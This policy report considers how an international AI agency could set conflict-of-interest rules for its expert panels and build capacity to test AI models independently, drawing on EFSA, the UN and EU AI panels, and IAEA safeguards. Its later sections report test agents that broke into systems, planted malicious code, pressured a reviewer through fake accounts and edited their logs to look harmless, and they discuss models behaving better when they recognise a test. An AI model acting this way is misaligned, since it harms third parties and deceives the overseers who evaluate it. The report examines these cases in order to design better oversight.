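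The policy also made recruitment harder, especially in fields where private companies pay for most of the innovation. People who had worked with EFSA for years said it had lost valuable experts because of the cooling-off periods and the limit on research money. Some prominent scientists may not apply, since being found to have a conflict of interest could damage their standing at their university. About 46% of survey respondents saw a high or moderate risk that the policy would keep leading experts away, while 39% saw little or none.

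It is hard to tell how much EFSA's science has suffered. Most respondents who gave an opinion thought its quality had improved, and citations of EFSA's journal rose by about 60% between 2020 and 2022. But neither measure shows what the missing experts would have added.

An AI agency would probably have a worse shortage of eligible experts than EFSA. A toxicologist can do important work with ordinary university laboratory equipment, but academics who study frontier models often need a developer's computing power. Rules as strict as EFSA's could leave the agency with panelists who know the published research well but have never seen how a developer builds or tests its latest model.

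The administrative workload is more manageable. EFSA's work on independence took about four full-time staff in 2019 and ten in 2022, when a computer failure forced staff to process declarations by hand. EFSA expected the number to settle at 6.5 from 2024. Its total budget in 2023 was €147 million.

### One panel's task or the authority's whole remit

EFSA and the European Parliament still disagree about how widely to look for conflicts of interest. EFSA judges an expert's current industry jobs and investments against its whole remit, but judges most other interests only against the work of the expert's panel. Parliament has repeatedly asked it to judge all interests against the whole remit.

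Parliament argues that a company may make several kinds of product, and a consultant's loyalty to a client may extend beyond one panel's subject. A scientist can currently advise a company on animal feed while sitting on a panel that deals with something else, and she has to leave the room only if a particular item overlaps with her consulting. The wider test would also be simpler to run, because staff would not have to argue about overlaps or screen the same person again for each new group.

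EFSA argues that the wider test would exclude too many people. Economisti Associati agreed, and warned that it would make it much harder for EFSA to find the experts it needs. Survey respondents were split almost evenly. EFSA's staff and experts were mostly opposed, and the evaluators suggested that supporters did not understand the practical consequences. That may be true, but the experts who opposed the change were also the people it could exclude.

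Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi proposed a compromise in which EFSA would check experts' interests against its whole remit but let people with minor conflicts take part in a reduced role. Another option is to consider which company an expert has ties to, as well as the subject. The European Chemicals Agency does this for research funding. A scientist who gets more than 25% of her research budget from one company cannot take part in decisions that directly concern that company. This addresses the concern about loyalty to a client and excludes far fewer people, though it would miss a scientist whose client stands to gain from a bad result for a competitor.

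EFSA's *Independence Policy review* (2024) records that EFSA kept its narrower test when it revised the policy in June 2024, after a group of board members had studied the evaluation. The revision closed two other gaps, one of which concerned scientists at national research bodies. These bodies had been doing a growing share of EFSA's work, and spending on outsourcing rose from €8–9 million in 2019 to nearly €35 million in 2022, but their scientists had no cooling-off period. According to EFSA (2024), these scientists now face the same requirements as members of working groups when they do the same work.

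The other change concerns board members, who used to decide among themselves how to handle their own conflicts of interest. EFSA's executive director now reviews their declarations and can exclude them from a discussion or vote. This is an improvement, but the board appoints the director, who may be reluctant to challenge it.

The narrower test would work much less well for an AI agency than it does for EFSA. Sweeteners and pesticides often come from different companies, so an expert can have ties to one industry and none to the other. A frontier developer's main product is a general-purpose model, which may create both cybersecurity and biological risks. If the developer pays a scientist to study the cybersecurity risks, she has a reason to treat the developer leniently when she sits on a panel about the biological risks.

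### One scientist's declaration

A hypothetical toxicologist at a public university applies to join EFSA's panel on food additives. She declares €1 million in research funding over the past two years, including €200,000 for work on additives. Companies provided €60,000 of that €200,000. These funding figures follow an example in EFSA's rules, and the rest of her declaration is invented.

| Declared interest | How EFSA treats it | Can she join? |
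|---|---|---|
| University salary | Public-interest work with no regulatory role | Yes |
| €8,000 of shares in a food company, sold last month | No cooling-off period after a sale | Yes |
| Current advice to a feed company, worth 4% of her earnings | Consultancy outside the panel's subject | Yes, but she must leave for any overlapping item |
| Husband's job at a packaging company | A spouse's industry job counts only if it concerns the panel's subject | Yes |
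| €60,000 of industry research money | €60,000 ÷ €200,000 = 30%, above the 25% limit | No |

The research money is enough to exclude her, even though it is only 6% of her total funding. She would have passed with another €40,000 of public money for additives research, because the €60,000 would then be exactly 25% of €240,000. The rule therefore limits the share of her additives funding that comes from industry rather than the amount. A colleague with €4 million of funding for additives research could take €1 million of it from companies and still join.

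She might also have passed if €20,000 of the industry money had gone to a project within an EU research programme, because only €40,000 would then count as private. That is 20% of her additives funding, or about 22% if EFSA also removed the €20,000 from the total.

Under Parliament's wider test, if all of her €1 million concerned food safety and the other €800,000 came from public sources, the private share would fall from 30% to 6%, and her research funding would no longer be a problem. However, the test would now cover the feed consultancy and her husband's job, and either could exclude her. Widening the remit without changing the 25% rule would make the screening stricter about jobs and consultancy but sometimes more lenient about research grants.

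Under the present rules, EFSA could still invite her to speak to the panel as a hearing expert. It could also give her a waiver to join a working group on additives if it could find nobody else with the knowledge it needed. She could then help write the draft, but she could not take part when the panel adopted it.

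## Conflict-of-interest rules for expert panels on AI

Two expert panels on AI already face the problem that EFSA has with food scientists. Some members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports to governments but has no power over firms, work for AI companies. Members of the EU's scientific panel, which helps officials enforce the AI Act, may not work for AI companies while they serve. Both panels started work in 2026, so it is too early to tell which rule produces better advice.

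### Who sits on the UN panel

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. According to Inquirer Plus, Guterres said they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The United States complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* that Ukraine was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

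Four of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main jobs at large US technology firms, namely Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Panel Members*). Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence with these members (Oweke, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The biographies in *Panel Members* also show that a fifth member is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, a sixth co-founded the technology company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist, and two others have smaller firms of their own. At least eight members, or 20%, therefore have a post at a company.

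### What the founding resolution requires

The resolution that created the panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest with their nomination and to keep doing so after their appointment. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) had only encouraged disclosure. But the final text neither assigns anyone to review the disclosures nor requires the UN to publish them. It bars only employees of the UN system, so people who work for AI companies can join.

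The resolution also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The nationality limit did little to restrain US companies, because their four employees on the panel come from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. The affiliation limit is also loose, since six frontier developers could each have two employees on the panel, or 30% of the seats.

Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed conflict-of-interest rules, so the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write them. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a meeting of all member states decides these rules. The newer approach gives governments less control over the panel, but its leaders write the rules for their own conflicts.

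### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report named the panel's donors without giving amounts or conditions. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. The report also contained no declarations of individual members' interests.

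Tucker and colleagues stressed that this is not evidence of capture. They object that readers cannot judge the risk for themselves. Few people would worry if a fund with technology wealth supplied 2% of the panel's money, but more might if it supplied 40%. The critics disclosed that Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published their article disclosed that it had received money from Omidyar too.

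Critics also objected to the panel's evidence. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. Conflict-of-interest rules would not solve this, because even 40 professors with no industry ties would have to rely on the developers' figures. The rules also would not address the complaint that the report's focus on catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some prominent members. Scientists tend to think their own subject is important, and the best remedy is for the panel to explain how it ranks topics.

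Tucker and colleagues made five proposals:

- publish a method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements;
- publish records of how the panel writes its reports, including meeting summaries and replies to outside experts;
- show where members disagree and how strong the evidence is for each position;
- publish every member's interests and every donor's amounts and conditions, and create a standing committee with rules on recusal;
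- pool donations so that no government pays for a particular report, and separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

They expect member states and UN staff to carry out the proposals on conflicts and funding, whereas Oweke expects the panel's leaders to write the conflict rules. Because it is unclear who is responsible, each side can wait for the other to act. The resolution does not stop panel members from publishing their own declarations now.

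The secretariat raises a concern because it sits within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. Oweke reports that member states had not wanted the secretariat placed there. The panel stated in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval. That statement is reassuring about formal control, but the office still coordinates the staff on whom the panel's 40 part-time experts depend.

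The same September statement announced the panel's findings on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Every frontier developer would find this conclusion uncomfortable, which is evidence that the industry does not control the panel.

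Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times investigated the panel's links to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding, but the panel would have been in a stronger position if it had published its members' interests and its donors' terms before the investigation.

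### The EU panel's stricter rule

The EU's panel is a closer precedent for the agency because it takes part in enforcement. Its experts can, by a simple majority, formally warn the Commission's AI Office that a general-purpose model poses a risk at EU level. Such a warning can lead to an evaluation of the model and new duties for its developer (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). A developer therefore has more to gain from a sympathetic member on this panel than from one on the UN's.

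The European Commission announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). According to the Commission, most work at universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research organisations and civil society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member.

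The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts from being employees of any AI provider, or having a contract with one, during their two-year term, but qualifies the ban with the words "which could affect their independence". The qualifier makes some sense, because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with an AI provider, but an expert could also use it to argue that a small consulting job is harmless. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) states the same ban without the qualifier. The agency should copy that version and exempt ordinary purchases.

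The ban has no cooling-off period, so a researcher could apply to the panel days after leaving a developer. The ban also does not cover shares. Candidates must declare a holding only if it is worth more than €10,000 in one company or carries at least 5% of the votes, so an expert could own €9,000 of shares in each of five developers and declare none of them. Officials decide case by case whether a declared holding matters.

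The declaration form requires candidates to disclose research support that they or their research institution received over the past five years, which is more than EFSA requires of academics. It also covers jobs, consulting, advisory boards, patents, and the interests of spouses, children and parents.

Commission officials review the forms and can reject a candidate or exclude her from particular meetings, drafts or votes. But the AI Office helps run the secretariat that checks for conflicts and also needs the panel's advice, so it may be tempted to be lenient with an expert who is hard to replace.

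The Commission publishes the experts' biographies and declarations in a single PDF. But it asks search engines not to list the declarations, so a journalist who searches for an expert's name may not find her declaration. It also promises to publish a declaration only while the expert serves, which would make it hard to check old opinions for conflicts of interest.

| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
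| Members | 40 | 60 |
| Current staff of AI companies | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Who reviews declarations | The founding resolution names nobody | Commission officials |
| Publication of declarations | Not required | Required during the expert's term |
| Power over developers | None | Can warn the AI Office, which can act |

### Three ways to disclose interests

Tucker and colleagues describe three other approaches to disclosure. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. WHO discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

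Each approach would have a weakness if the agency used it alone. Suppose an expert takes a €50,000 consulting job with a developer in March, and her panel meets in April. A public database would not show the job by then if experts updated their entries only every January. Disclosure before the meeting would reveal it, but perhaps too late to find a replacement. She might be franker with a confidential committee than with the public, and the committee could tell her to stand aside, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done its job.

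Tucker and colleagues prefer the public database for the UN panel. The agency could combine all three approaches, because they deal with different parts of the problem. Experts would update a public database before every meeting, and a standing committee would decide what each conflict requires.

### Whether to eliminate conflicts or manage them

In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) urged the Commission to keep everyone with a conflict of interest off the EU panel. ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly, so officials could not manage conflicts and would have to eliminate them. It also warned that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceutical case in March 2024.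 This warning is a good practical argument, because a developer that lost a licence could appeal on the grounds that a panel member had ties to a competitor.

ICCL weakened its case, however, by quoting a US official who said that neutral academic experts were becoming rare in many fields, while assuring the Commission that finding enough impartial ones would not be difficult. Oweke agrees that industry funds much of AI research. Neither says what share of academics take this money, though that share greatly affects how strict a panel can be.

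The two panels suggest that excluding experts who currently work in industry is feasible. The EU filled all 60 seats without them, even though it could take no more than three experts from any one country. Under the EU's conflict-of-interest rule, the UN would probably have had to replace six of its 40 members: the four at US firms and those at Sberbank and Multiverse Computing. It could surely have found six others among its more than 2,600 candidates, though perhaps not six who knew as much about how large companies build AI.

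Research funding is a harder case. The EU's rules allow experts to join after declaring industry money, so its success does not show that 60 suitable experts exist who have never taken any. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees found that even critics of corporate influence often have past ties to DeepMind. If so, a ban on all past industry funding could leave a panel with few people who have worked on large models.

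Before the UN panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A core committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the main report. Its members could not currently work for industry or government or earn significant consulting fees from either, but former employees could join. Working groups of 15 to 20 experts would supply the committee with reports, and each group could include up to three people with industry ties. A separate council of companies would comment on drafts.

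The ban on government ties is worth copying, since a developer could influence the agency's panels through a friendly member state. The three industry seats are riskier to copy. They would make up only 15% to 20% of a working group, but their holders might be the only members who had seen a developer's internal tests, and the others would probably defer to them. The agency could get the same information by questioning them as experts at hearings instead of giving them seats.

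### A model rule for the agency's panels

The agency should eliminate ties that give someone a direct stake in its decisions and manage any other ties. In the table below, "developer" means a frontier developer or a company with a large stake in one.

| A candidate's tie | What she may do |
|---|---|
| Works or consults for a developer, or owns its shares | Give evidence as a hearing expert |
| Left a job at a developer in the past two years | Give evidence as a hearing expert |
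| Gets more than 25% of her research support from developers in total | Give evidence as a hearing expert |
| Gets 25% or less from them | Join, but stand aside from items about a company that funds her |
| Works for another AI company | Join, but stand aside from items that affect that company |
| Makes AI policy for a government | Give evidence as a hearing expert |

The two-year wait and the 25% limit come from EFSA's rules. Research support should include free computing, which may be worth more to an AI researcher than a cash grant. The rule for other AI companies is milder than the EU's because a professor whose small firm sells crop-monitoring software, for example, has little stake in most decisions about frontier models.

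This rule could still leave some subjects short of experts. Suppose 300 qualified people apply for 30 seats. The panel needs six people who understand how AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and only 20 of the applicants do. If eight of the 20 work for developers, 12 remain. If the limits on recent jobs and research money exclude five more, seven candidates remain for the six seats. A ban on any industry tie in the past five years might leave only three. These numbers are invented, but a rule that leaves enough candidates for the panel as a whole can still leave too few for its most important seats.

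If the agency cannot fill a seat under the conflict-of-interest rule, it should leave the seat empty and rely on expert testimony. In an emergency, the agency could let someone with a conflict help with a single draft but not vote on it, and the agency should publish its reasons. Relaxing the rule for the whole panel would admit many people with conflicts to solve a shortage in one subject.

A standing committee should review the declarations, and its members should neither sit on the panels nor recruit for them. The agency should publish each expert's declaration before her first meeting, with amounts in broad bands and without her home address or her children's names. It should also publish every recusal and the name, employer and written evidence of every expert who appears at a hearing, except for details that would help an attacker. Each declaration should stay online for at least ten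 years after the expert leaves, so that anyone who later doubts an opinion can check who paid the people who wrote it.

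## Building the agency's own capacity to test AI systems

Conflict-of-interest rules do not free the agency from relying on developers' figures, so it also has to test models itself or pay others to do it. The IAEA similarly relies on governments to report how much uranium and plutonium they hold and what they do with it, but over several decades it has built laboratories that help it check those reports.

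### How the IAEA checks a declaration

The IAEA's own laboratories are at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. According to Reuters, inspectors send them chemicals from declared nuclear sites and dust they wipe off surfaces. The dust is useful because nuclear work always releases a little material, which is very hard to clean up completely. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, explains that uranium particles can reveal a plant's past and current activities.

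To take a dust sample, an inspector opens a packaged kit at the site and wipes a cloth over a surface (Wagman, in *Life cycle of a sample*). She seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to Seibersdorf. Staff there remove the names of the country and the site from the label (IAEA, 2016). This keeps the process confidential and makes it harder for an analyst to favor her own government.

The laboratory then screens the cloth for radioactive isotopes and prepares it for detailed analysis. A stray particle from someone's clothes could become false evidence against a country, so the laboratory filters its air and staff pass through air showers before they enter (IAEA's *Swipe Check*).

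The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf can analyse no more than 20% of the dust samples, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. The rest go to 25 approved national laboratories in 12 member states and at the European Commission. In 2016, the network included laboratories in both Russia and the United States, so neither country had to rely only on its rival's scientists.

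The IAEA also sends laboratories blank cloths and samples whose contents it already knows. If a laboratory finds uranium on a blank cloth, its equipment is probably contaminated. Finally, the IAEA compares the results with the state's declaration. If the state declares that a plant enriches uranium to 5%, there should be no particles enriched to 60% on the plant's pipes.

This system is expensive and has struggled to keep up with demand. The IAEA spent roughly €80 million modernising Seibersdorf in a project that ended in 2015. *The Need to Expand* records that the number of dust samples rose from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade, while the network hardly grew. Inspectors also carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

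### The uranium particles in Iran

In 2003, Iran told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without testing them on nuclear material. Inspectors took dust samples at a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran. Iran at first refused sampling at the workshop, and renovated it before letting inspectors take samples in August.

The samples from both sites contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while highly enriched uranium is at least 20%. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. Independent analysis had helped to expose Iran's false declaration.

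The origin of the highly enriched particles was harder to establish. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, while others suspected that Iran had made the material itself. The parts had come from Pakistan, which gave the IAEA similar parts to test in 2005. The results supported Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA still could not account for all the contamination.

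Disputes of this kind can last for decades. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that Iran had still not credibly explained traces of nuclear material at three other sites. The IAEA judged that those sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s.

An AI agency should expect the same difficulty. Its testers might find that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and the developer might reply that the test was unrealistic. The developer could be right, as Iran was about most of the particles. To find out, the agency would need the right to demand training records, older versions of the model and interviews with engineers. It should also record its testers' observations separately from their interpretations, so that a dispute over the interpretations doesn't obscure the observations.

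### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most parts of the IAEA's system have a counterpart in AI testing, but none of them carries over perfectly.

| At the IAEA | At the AI agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dust sample | Access to a model | The developer can change or delete the model |
| Measuring instruments | Private sets of test questions | A developer that sees the questions can train on them |
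| Coded labels | Graders who don't know which model they are scoring | A model's style may identify it |
| Seibersdorf | The agency's own computing | Some models may run only on the developer's servers |
| Approved national laboratories | National AI institutes | Few exist, and they may all depend on the same developers for access |
| Samples with known contents | Models with faults that the agency planted | Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones |
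| State's declaration | The developer's own test results, filed in advance | Developers don't all measure the same things |

The first weakness is serious because a model is only a file. A developer can delete it without leaving a physical trace like the dust that inspectors can sample after a state dismantles a centrifuge hall. The developer can also train the model further the day after the agency approves it.

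A cryptographic hash would help the agency detect whether a model's weights have changed since it tested them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. The agency could calculate the hash of the weights it tested, and an inspector could later calculate it again from the weights on the developer's servers. If the two codes match, the weights are the same. But the hash doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools that the developer puts around the weights, and these can change what users are able to do with the model. The inspector also has to know which servers to check. The agency would therefore need a log of every version in public use. It would also need to run a short retest after any further training, and a full one if the results changed much.

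A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it normally would. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test, and researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model can deceive testers in this way without anyone intending it, because it can learn from its training what a test looks like. The agency should make its tests resemble real work and compare the results with records of how the model behaves for ordinary customers.

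If testers send their questions through the developer's normal online service, its staff may be able to read the questions, and the agency can't be sure which version of the model it is testing. The agency would do better to run the model's weights on its own machines, but the developer will worry about theft, and its software may need special chips. Google, for example, runs its models largely on chips it designs itself. A workable compromise is to run the tests on a locked group of machines inside the developer's data centre. The weights would never leave the building, and the agency would control the test programs and the logs.

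None of this is necessary for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The US government's testing centre has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Because the weights were already public, Z.ai could not withhold the model from American testers. The agency will find open-weight models the easiest to test and secret models, which may be more capable, the hardest.

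### What government testers can do in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best model for the agency's laboratory. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, so it does not have to rely on developers for all its computing. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the British department that runs it. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)).

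*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute recruits good engineers even though it pays less than private companies. This is encouraging for the agency, which could not match the labs' salaries either. But many of these recruits come from the companies whose models they test. The institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The agency would therefore need the entry rules on former employers from the start.

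The institute's main weakness is access to models, because it has agreements with the major developers but no legal power to make them hand over a model. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official justified the request on the grounds that they were American companies (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

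The US government dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. If the agency had 30 days to object to a release and received the model 17 days late, it would have only 13 days left to test it. The period for objecting should therefore start on the day the testers get full access, not the day the developer applies.

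The US centre is closer to most of the developers than its British counterpart, but ABC News reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. That request may well be in the public interest, but a tester should not need a developer's help to get its budget.

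CAISI's access is voluntary too. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions is useful because a model that normally refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping, and someone could find a way around the refusal.

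The centre has also moved closer to the White House. According to two former officials cited by ABC News, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to transfer three of its senior officials there. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to suit the industry, while supporters think the centre could gain influence and funding. Because the centre no longer publishes its results, outsiders have little way to tell which side is right.

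The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, for an evaluation, and to appoint outside experts to carry it out. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025, and some of them worked on promoting AI rather than supervising it. It planned to buy much of its technical help through a tender worth about €9 million.

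| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | $10 million a year | About 125 staff in 2025, not all on supervision |
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Law, backed by fines |
| Main way to obstruct it | A developer or its home government withholds a model | A developer ends its agreement, or the White House steps in | A developer delays, or challenges a request in court |

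The agency would need legal powers like the EU's, so that a developer could not shut it out, and technical staff like Britain's, who would know how to test the models it obtained.

### What the British testers found in July 2026

The institute's best-known result came from a routine test of hacking skills that began on 25 July 2026. 吕 (2026) reports in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* that testers ran several models 122 times. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the real internet. The institute counted 19 separate incidents, 17 involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

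In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It looked up the project's code reviewers and created fake accounts to pressure one of them. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer eventually rejected the code.

The institute, rather than either developer, brought these incidents to light. It said it had never seen such clear signs of autonomy and deception in the real world without prompting a model to show them. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic then did its own analysis.

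The institute was also partly to blame. Its testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the results do not show how often the public versions would do this. The experiment also exposed real people to an attack. A public tester can cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent, so the agency has to budget for secure test networks and for staff who can stop a test at any hour.

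As with the Iranian particles, the two sides disagreed about what the evidence meant. Newer models behaved better in later tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether training had improved the models or the models had detected that they were being tested. An agency that cannot tell which explanation is right could approve a dangerous model because it passed the tests.

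The number of runs matters as well. If 10 of 122 runs go wrong, the rate is about 8%. At that rate, a tester who could afford only ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing nothing unusual:

(112/122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

With 30 runs, the chance falls to about 8%. This calculation treats all the runs as alike, although most of the incidents involved one model. Still, it shows how a small budget can make a model look safe. The institute has similarly warned that a model may do much better on hacking tests if testers let it use more computing power, and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

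About five weeks after the institute published its findings on Mythos 5, Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1. The timing may be a coincidence. But testers who depend on a company's goodwill know that an embarrassing report could lose them access to the next model, and that knowledge alone may make them more cautious about what they publish.

### Who should run the tests

In-house testing gives the agency the most control. Its own staff choose the questions, keep them secret and build up experience from one model to the next. The rules on owning shares in developers or later working for them also apply to these staff directly. However, staff could still adopt their lab contacts' view of the risks, and a developer could prevent testing by withholding a model. Member states should make giving the agency access a legal condition of selling a model in their markets.

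Contracted evaluators, private companies and nonprofits that test models for a fee, can supply skills that the agency needs only occasionally. A chemical weapons specialist, for example, may have little to do at the agency between large tests. But the best evaluators often work for developers too. A company that earned $8 million a year from developers and $2 million from the agency would have a strong financial reason not to upset the developers, even if nobody at the company ever discussed it.

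The agency should therefore bar a contractor from testing any developer that has paid it in the past two years. The agency should choose contractors itself, ideally by lot from an approved list, and pay them regardless of what they find. It should also obtain access to the model and pass that access on to the contractor, because a contractor that has to ask the developer for access will want to stay on good terms with it to get access again. These rules could leave very few eligible contractors in a small field. If so, the agency should train its own specialists instead of relaxing the rules.

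National institutes could repeat the agency's tests, much as the IAEA shares its samples with partner laboratories. These institutes have public funding and can handle some secret information. But a government that wants to protect its companies could pressure its institute. CAISI would be an awkward partner because its official job includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Even if its technical work were excellent, other states would have good reason to doubt a lenient result for an American model.

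The agency should not depend on an institute in a developer's home country to judge that developer's models. It could send each important test to two institutes in different countries and keep each from seeing the other's results until both had reported. It should also send them a few models with planted faults. If an institute missed three out of four, the agency would know not to rely on it when it found nothing wrong with a real model.

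This network would take time to build. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides the UK, but a country can open an institute without having the staff or computing power to test a frontier model. The agency could begin with two or three capable institutes and pay to train others. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Common software makes tests easier to repeat, but if all the members used the same software and questions, they would miss the same problems. At least some of the questions and scoring methods should therefore be independent.

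Supervised testing by the developer is the cheapest choice and the easiest to capture. The company runs the test while an inspector watches, so the agency needs few machines and the weights stay with the company. But the developer's engineers know the system far better than the inspector does, and can choose settings that hide a weakness without lying. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software from the regulator.

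Some tests may still have to happen this way, for example when a developer is still training a model that only its own data centre can run. The agency should then supply the test program, choose some of the settings on the day and keep a complete copy of the logs. It should also rerun a random selection of the tests on its locked machines. A developer's own test should never be the only basis for a licence.

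The safest arrangement is for the agency's own staff to run the main tests on every frontier model and for national institutes to repeat the most important ones. Contractors would fill gaps in expertise, and developers would run only the tests that nobody else could. This overlap costs money, but it means a developer would have to influence several organisations to hide a single fault.

### A budget for 150 technical staff

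Suppose 150 of the agency's 200 technical staff test 20 models a year, while the other 50 work on standards and licences. Testing each model takes 500 rented chips for eight weeks, or 672,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, the computing costs about $2 million per model.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 150 × $250,000 | $37.5 million | Assumption, as in the example on paid leave |
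| Extra pay for scarce specialists | 30 × $200,000 | $6 million | Assumption |
| Security, legal and office staff | 50 × $150,000 | $7.5 million | Assumption |
| Paid leave for people who quit | 15% of 150 × $250,000 | $5.6 million | Assumption, as in the example on paid leave |
| Computing for main tests | 20 × $2 million | $40 million | Assumption |
| Computing for retests and new tests | Half the cost of the main tests | $20 million | Assumption |
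| Secure buildings and networks | Fixed sum | $10 million | Assumption |
| Contracted evaluators | 10 × $1 million | $10 million | Assumption |
| Repeat tests by national institutes | 20 × $500,000 | $10 million | Assumption |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | $14.7 million | Assumption |
| **Total** | | **$161.3 million** | |

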